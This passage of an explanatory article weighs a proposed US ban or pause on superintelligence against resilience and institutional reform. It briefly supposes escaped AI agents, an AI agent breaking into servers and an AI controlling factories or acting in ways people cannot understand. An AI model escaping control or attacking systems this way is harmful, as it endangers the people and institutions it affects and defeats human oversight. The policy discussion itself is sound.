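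Even some campaigners for stronger controls are reluctant for the US to act first. Brendan Steinhauser, who leads the Alliance for Secure AI, praised Sanders and Casar for taking superintelligence seriously but declined to endorse their ban. He favours a "more measured approach", and had earlier called for an enforceable and verifiable deal between Trump and Xi.

### Resilience and reform instead of a ban

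Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan question whether a ban should be the main goal. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), they accept that AI is transformative and may automate much AI research, but they do not assume that this leads to superintelligence. They expect AI's effects to be limited more by how slowly people and organisations adapt than by what AI can do. They therefore want to reform institutions and make society more resilient, which they consider the most neglected defence.

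Resilience has some practical advantages over a ban. A hospital that can work without its computers is better protected against escaped AI agents, criminals and power cuts. Resilience doesn't require anyone to define recursive self-improvement or verify what happens in foreign data centres, and one country can begin without waiting for the rest. Anthropic agrees with part of this reasoning, since it expects slow processes such as drug trials and elections to limit how quickly life changes for most people, even after AI can build its own successors.

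Supporters of a pause can reply that these delays apply mainly to beneficial uses. A company needs permission to sell a new drug, but an AI agent can break into a server without it. Slow institutions may also be a weakness if AI research inside a laboratory speeds up while the reforms meant to manage it take years. Resilience measures such as backup systems could help people survive a serious cyberattack, but they might not protect anyone from an AI that controls factories or acts in ways people cannot understand.

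A pause and resilience measures are compatible in principle. Conitzer's working group included resilience among its conditions for going ahead, and a pause would give governments more time to build it. But the two compete for political attention, and resilience is useful even if recursive self-improvement turns out to be slow or harmless. The case for a pause depends more on the danger being large and near, and on someone being able to check whether others have stopped.
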